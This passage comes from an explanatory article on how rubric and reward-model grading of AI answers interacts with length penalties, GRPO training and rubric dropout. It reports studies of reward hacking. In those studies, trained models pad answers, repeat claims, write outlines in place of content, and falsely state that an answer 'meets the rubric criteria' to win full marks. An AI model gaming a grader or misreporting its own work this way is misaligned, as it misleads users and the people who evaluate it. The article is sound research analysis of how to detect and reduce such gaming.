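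Cruz and Rey-Blanco didn't compare long and short versions of the same answers, so the 0.47 doesn't measure how much brevity itself lowers a score. MDIA refuses some unsafe requests, and refusals tend to be short. It may also have written less about cases it couldn't interpret.

A later version of MDIA comes closer to a test. Cruz and Rey-Blanco told it to keep the body of each answer under 3,000 characters, and to cut filler but never doses, thresholds or warning signs. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 0.617 to 0.627. Since the shorter answers incurred 0.047 less in length charges, a rise of only 0.011 implies that the score before the charge fell by about 0.036. A second grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lowered its score from 0.677 to 0.659. (One footnote in the paper reports a rise, but the tables and the discussion report a fall.)

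Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude that the cap didn't remove required content, because the number of answers scoring zero went from 83 to 80. That number would not change if an answer fell from 0.8 to 0.6. The graders may have noticed missing content, or they may have stopped giving credit for padding. Only clinicians reading both versions could tell which. The 0.011 rise in the score is also well within the margin of error, as the standard error of the later score was about 0.023.

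Cruz and Rey-Blanco make sensible suggestions, though they have a commercial interest in a benchmark that suits their system. They propose having clinicians check how quality changes with length, testing whether the benefit of length levels off, and exempting references and supplementary material from the length penalty. The current rule deducts as much per character for references as for pleasantries.

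### Why one slope cannot fit every task or section

Suppose that each extra character adds an amount $d$ to what an answer is really worth, and a further amount $b$ that it doesn't deserve. An experiment that asks models to write more measures the total, $b+d$. A developer who charges the whole amount removes all the benefit of length, including the deserved part, and the adjusted score is then wrong by

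$$-d\,(L-2000)$$

Subtracting points for length scores long answers too low and short answers too high. The adjustment is exact only if $d$ is zero, meaning that extra text does not improve an answer on average. If $d$ is larger than $b$, the raw score is more accurate than the adjusted one.

The value of $d$ depends on the task. A request to translate a patient leaflet has a natural length, while a request to list the possible causes of a symptom may need two pages. OpenAI's own rates show how much the total varies. The length penalty on HealthBench Hard is nearly twenty times the penalty on HealthBench Consensus, where the models already score about 95 and extra text can add little. Even within one version of the benchmark, the same rate applies to emergencies that need two sentences and cases that need a long explanation.

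The relationship between length and score probably isn't linear either. MDIA's averages suggest that scores rise far more between very short and medium answers than between medium and long ones. A linear penalty subtracts the same amount per character at every length, so it can be too high for the paragraph that names the right drug and too low for the twelfth paragraph. The tanh function in the AlpacaEval regression allows for some levelling off, and a developer with enough data could similarly fit a curve to a rubric score.

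The value of added length can also differ between sections of a single response. In an incident report, another 500 characters of Evidence might quote the log entries that the rubric asks for and earn 6 points, while another 500 characters of Summary might earn nothing. A developer who estimates one slope for the whole report could arrive at a penalty of 3 points per 500 characters, which would remove half of what the added Evidence deserved. The penalty also depends only on total length, so a writer could cut 300 characters of log entries, add 300 characters of introduction to the Summary, and receive the same penalty.

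Separate rates and reference lengths for each section would help, but each rate needs its own experiment, and the right length for Evidence still varies from fault to fault. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also responded differently to MDIA's shorter answers, so a rate estimated with one grader may not suit the other.

Reading time is a separate reason to subtract points for length, unrelated to correcting the grader. A clinician with a patient waiting may prefer 2,000 good characters to 4,000 slightly better ones. A developer can reasonably penalize length for this reason, but the size of the penalty should be based on data from readers, such as how long they take to find the dose in each version, rather than on how steeply a grader's scores rise with length.

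### Why a length charge does not identify repetition

A length penalty does little to correct for repetition in answers A and B, the two reports on the full disk. Answer B restates the cause twice, which adds about 70 characters. At the rate for HealthBench Professional, this repetition would lower its score by 0.2 points out of 100, while under the original rubric it raises the score by 33. Both reports are far below 2,000 characters, so both would also receive about 5 points for brevity.

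To cancel the gain from repetition, the penalty would have to be about 160 times higher, at nearly half a point per character. A report would then lose 47 points for adding a useful 100-character sentence. No single rate can match the penalty to the gain, because the gain depends on how many criteria require the same fact and the penalty depends on how many characters it takes to state it.

A character count also can't distinguish a repeated claim from a new one. If Answer A gained 70 characters stating the number of lost orders, which the reader needs, it would lose the same 0.2 points that Answer B loses for restating the cause. A writer trying to avoid the penalty will first cut the text that earns the fewest points per character. Under a rubric with duplicate criteria, a restated cause earns many points for few characters, so it would be among the last things cut.

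Shortening an output can leave bad text in place. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that halving the length limit during training made answers much shorter but barely more appropriate. A length penalty can limit how much a model writes, but someone still has to merge the duplicate criteria or remove the repeated claims.

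## What training on these scores does to answers

Developers who only compare finished models can often tolerate a grader that gives repetitive reports two extra points out of 100, because most models differ by more than that. But if they train a model on the same grader's scores, nearly every report the model writes may become repetitive.

### How training enlarges a small bias

In GRPO, a common method of training on a grader's scores, the model answers each prompt several times and a program compares the scores within that group. If $R_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, the answer's advantage is

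$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose a model writes eight incident reports with the same correct content. Four restate the cause and score 0.62, and the other four state it once and score 0.60. The mean is 0.61 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Scores of 0.80 and 0.40 would give the same advantages, so when nothing else separates the answers, a gap of 0.02 affects training as much as a gap of 0.40.

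If the reports also differ in accuracy, $\sigma$ is larger and the restatement matters less in each update. But its small effects accumulate, because restating the cause works the same way every time, while finding the right cause takes different reasoning for every fault. Suppose 10 per cent of reports restate the cause at first, and each training step multiplies the odds of restatement by 1.02. The share rises to 45 per cent after 100 steps, 85 per cent after 200 and 98 per cent after 300, even though the average score rises by less than two points over the whole run.

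This training can only reinforce habits the model already shows occasionally, because the grader scores only what the model writes. The shortcuts the model finds therefore depend partly on its earlier training.

### Reward models and longer answers

Developers first met this problem with reward models trained on people's choices between answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Shen and colleagues in which ordinary reward models learned to score longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) attributed most of the gain in reward during training to longer answers, and found that a reward based on length alone could reproduce most of the improvement from training with a reward model.

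Developers have since selected their training data to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempted each problem 100 times. The researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution from these attempts, averaging 171 and 184 words. They then had the same model write a longer version of the correct solution, averaging 477 words.

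A reward model passes if it scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. If length has no influence, it should pass equally often with the concise and the verbose version.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of length from inside each reward model. Before it produces a score, a reward model represents the answer as a list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. They averaged these lists for the verbose solutions and for the concise ones, took the difference, and scaled it to unit length to get a direction $\mathbf{p}$. They then subtracted the part of each list that lies along that direction:

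$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The table shows how often each reward model passed, in per cent, before and after this change.

| Reward model | Concise: before | Concise: after | Verbose: before | Verbose: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
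| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, has the familiar preference for length. It can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually picks the correct one when that is also much longer. The four newer models make the opposite mistake. AllenAI's often prefers a short wrong solution to a long right one, and a model trained on its scores might learn to leave out working that it needs. (Some of the longer versions may also contain new mistakes, in which case they deserved the lower score.)

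Removing the length direction closed most of the gap for three of the newer models. It had little effect on Skywork-Llama-8B, whose gain of 2.1 points was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's two pass rates became nearly equal, but only because both fell slightly below chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broader test of reward models, fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

Fein and colleagues tested the corrected scores by having each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to everyday requests, not by training a model on them. They calculated the length directions from similar requests. The average correlation between reward and length, ignoring its sign, fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the chosen answers had a better length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models. On held-out mathematics problems, the share of chosen answers that were correct rose from 62.1 to 62.8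 per cent. Choosing among 64 answers is a much weaker test of a reward model than hundreds of training steps, in which the model being trained could find other ways to exploit it. The method also needs access to the grader's internal numbers, so it can't be used with most commercial graders.

### How much chatbots write beyond what a question needs

If training on human preferences or model grades had made chatbots wordy, they should write too much even when a few words would do, and many of them do. Borisov and colleagues built YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that each have a very short sufficient answer. Some are simple factual questions, such as which planet is the largest, some ask for a single line of code, and the rest are so vague that the best reply is a brief request for clarification. The score for each prompt is the number of characters beyond the sufficient answer. A model's overall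 score is the average of its median scores on the three types of prompt.

The typical number of extra characters varied by an order of magnitude across 76 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy, with an average of 23, while GPT-5.2 averaged 87. Newer models tended to write more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across the 57 models with known dates. Release date therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation, and the correlation could easily be due to chance.

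These results don't show that grading caused the excess. Borisov and colleagues suspect that training influenced it, but they measured finished models and didn't compare versions trained with different rewards. GPT-3.5 Turbo's result also complicates the explanation, since OpenAI trained that model on human preferences too. The excess also varies with the type of prompt. Grok 4 Fast wrote 1.5 extra characters on the coding prompts and 153.5 on the factual ones, which looks more like separate tendencies than a general tendency to write more. Developers may also want a chatbot to add context because they think users like it.

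Studies that follow one model through training give better evidence. As Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics, the average length of its answers to HealthBench questions grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names emotions in its own words and learned to exploit a score that ignores repetition. The scoring formula disregards synonyms, so redundant words are not penalized, and each additional guess has some chance of matching the reference. After training, the model produced long lists of emotion words. Scores that ignore repeated claims in an incident report could have a similar effect if they also don't penalize wrong guesses.

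### Claiming to meet the rubric

A model can also earn credit by stating that its answer meets the requirements. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this in *OPD Before RL*, which compares two ways to prepare small Qwen2.5 models for training on rubric scores. In both, only a larger teacher model saw the rubric. In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher had instructions to write answers that would score as highly as possible without mentioning the rubric, and the small model learned to imitate these complete answers. In on-policy distillation, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word.

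Wang and colleagues then trained both versions on rubric scores from Qwen3-32B. One science prompt asked for a derivation of a formula from statistical physics. The version that had started by imitating answers wrote that the formula "is derived", that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave it full marks. The other version supplied actual formulas and scored 0.648.

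To see how common this was, Wang and colleagues searched the science answers for phrases that claimed correctness or compliance with the rubric. After 600 training steps, the search flagged 75.2 per cent of answers from the version that had imitated the teacher and 1.7 per cent from the other. They then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. An answer lost credit for a criterion if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for the required content.

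| Preparation before rubric training | Original score | After regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.894 | 0.889 |

Nearly all of the fall came from the new instructions. The first score had already fallen to 0.422 before the program checked the quotations. The original grader could therefore reject many of the empty claims when told to look for them.

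The second row is a weaker control than it appears. Only 1.7 per cent of that version's answers were flagged, so its average could barely have changed however harshly the grader scored them. A fairer test would regrade a random sample of unflagged answers from both versions to see how much the stricter prompt lowers the scores of honest answers.

In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues applied a similar prompt to every answer, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On the same science benchmark, the 3B and 7B models trained to imitate answers scored 0.682 and 0.815, while the distilled versions scored 0.735 and 0.829. All four scores are far above 0.404, so either these models made fewer empty claims or GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for some of them.

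Changing the teacher's instructions didn't solve the problem. In another run, Wang and colleagues asked the teacher to write a complete answer but didn't tell it to maximise the score. After rubric training, the small model began writing outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to "Provide a quantitative example" without giving a proper one, and still scored 30 out of 30. A simple search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6 per cent of answers, though some may have been legitimate advice. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

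Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers sometimes contained claims of compliance, which the small model copied and rubric training then reinforced. Once the habit is widespread, the rubric score can do little to correct it. In 41.2 per cent of the groups they examined, all eight answers received full marks, so a real derivation scored no higher than an empty claim.

This shortcut would work well in a sectioned report. A model could write "The root cause is identified and supported by log evidence" under Cause, and a careless grader might accept it without noticing that it doesn't say what the cause is.

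### Penalising length during training

The reward in Wang and colleagues' experiments already included a penalty for overlong answers. The penalty couldn't prevent empty claims of compliance, because such a claim is much shorter than the work it replaces.

Length penalties can stop answers from growing. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three rewards for a model that reasons about sound. With a rubric but no length penalty, answers grew until their length became unstable. With both, their length stayed within a narrow range. With a reward based on the outcome alone, answers shrank almost to nothing. This is a comparison of length, so it can't show whether the penalty removed padding or useful reasoning.

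The effect of a length penalty also depends on how developers combine it with the task reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) distinguishes adding a length term to the task reward from multiplying the task reward by a length term. Adding the term lowered the task reward at every strength tested, while the task reward kept improving with multiplication.

One likely reason is that an additive length penalty, like HealthBench's, can give a blank page a higher score than a good report. Suppose a report loses 0.10 for every 100 words. A 1,000-word report that scores 0.90 on the rubric ends at −0.10, while a blank page gets 0. If the penalty instead multiplies the score by 0.5, the report gets 0.45 and the blank page gets 0. Multiplication can still favour thin reports, because one that scores 0.60 and keeps nine-tenths of its score gets 0.54, which beats the fuller report's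 0.45. *AffectGPT-RL* also multiplies the reward by its penalties, which it bases on the number of emotion words in the answer and in the reference.

The result about adding and multiplying concerns the reward used in training. Concluding that the shorter answers were as useful would require judgments from a separate grader or, better, from readers.

### Criteria against known tricks

Another remedy is to add criteria that penalise the unwanted behaviour directly. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that RIFL, a training method introduced in *AdvancedIF* (2025), adds a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures to each rubric. Someone has to write those criteria, and they can cover only tricks that the developers have already noticed.

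A specially trained version of Llama 4 Maverick graded answers during training, and OpenAI's o3-mini checked the quality of the results. The trained model met every criterion on an average of 58.1 per cent of the benchmark's tasks. That figure reflects the whole training method, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the negative criteria. It is also a poor measure of padding, because a wordy answer can meet every criterion unless one of them asks for brevity.

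Criteria of this kind helped little in Ryu and colleagues' medical training. A criterion against empty claims of compliance might work better, since Qwen3-32B detected many of them once it had the right instructions. But Wang and colleagues used those instructions to regrade answers, not to train a model. A model trained with them might learn to make the same claims in less obvious words.

### Rubric dropout

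Rubric dropout is meant to make shortcuts less reliable without anyone listing them. At each training step, a program ignores a new random share of the criteria, always keeping at least three. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The method needs no additional calls to the grader. Scale Labs, the research group at Scale AI, described it in September 2026 as a one-line fix.

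Yang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3 models of three sizes. They trained on RubricHub's medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks, HealthBench Hard and ResearchQA. Claude costs about 20 times as much per word, so they used it only for these checks.

Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72 per cent. The table gives Claude's scores without dropout and with half the criteria dropped, where "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

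| Model and subject | Best, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Best, dropout | Late, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late score in five of the six rows and hardly changed the score on the training rubric. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In every row, the best score without dropout is higher than the late average with it, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment could do as well or better. Choosing that moment requires regular checks by a second grader, and dropout is most useful to developers who can't run them. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping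 none.

The medical gains may also be partly due to chance, because Yang and colleagues ran nearly every version only once. They ran the 4B medical model twice with half the criteria dropped, and its late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the run without dropout. The 7.0-point gain for the largest science model is more convincing, though it also comes from a single run.

The main weakness of dropout for concise reports is that training still favors the same answers on average. Yang and colleagues show that dropping each criterion with probability $f$ multiplies an answer's expected advantage by $1-f$, before the program divides by the standard deviation. The random selection also adds noise, especially when an answer's advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Under the six-criterion rubric for the full disk, the repetitive Answer B beats the concise Answer A on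 two criteria. If a program drops three of the six at random, it drops both of those only one time in five, and the answers then tie. Answer B scores higher the other four times.

Yang and colleagues noticed the problem with duplicates and proposed block dropout, which groups similarly worded criteria and drops them together. If three criteria test the same fact and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, all three disappear 12.5 per cent of the time when dropped independently and 50 per cent of the time when dropped as a block. The benefit is smaller in a rubric as short as the one for the full disk, where the three criteria about the cause, treated as a block, would all be removed only a quarter of the time because of the rule about keeping three criteria.

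One of their published rubrics shows why duplicates matter. The question asks at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion calls for the answer to say that the injury is much less common after age 5 and very rare after 7. Another calls for a separate "Upper Age Limit" section with the same information. A third requires two synonymous medical terms to appear at least twice each. The rubric also calls for a brief answer. The grouping is imperfect, since it puts two criteria about the age of peak incidence in different blocks.

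In the main comparison, block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout for every model size and subject. The largest gain, for the 4B medical model, comes from the later of two pairs of runs. In the earlier pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

Yang and colleagues also found that late in training without dropout, every science answer reached the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists. With dropout, the models' word choices stayed more varied, which suggests less reliance on templates but doesn't establish that the answers were shorter or less repetitive. Claude's scores don't establish that either, because Claude was also applying a rubric and would penalise padding only where a criterion mentioned it.
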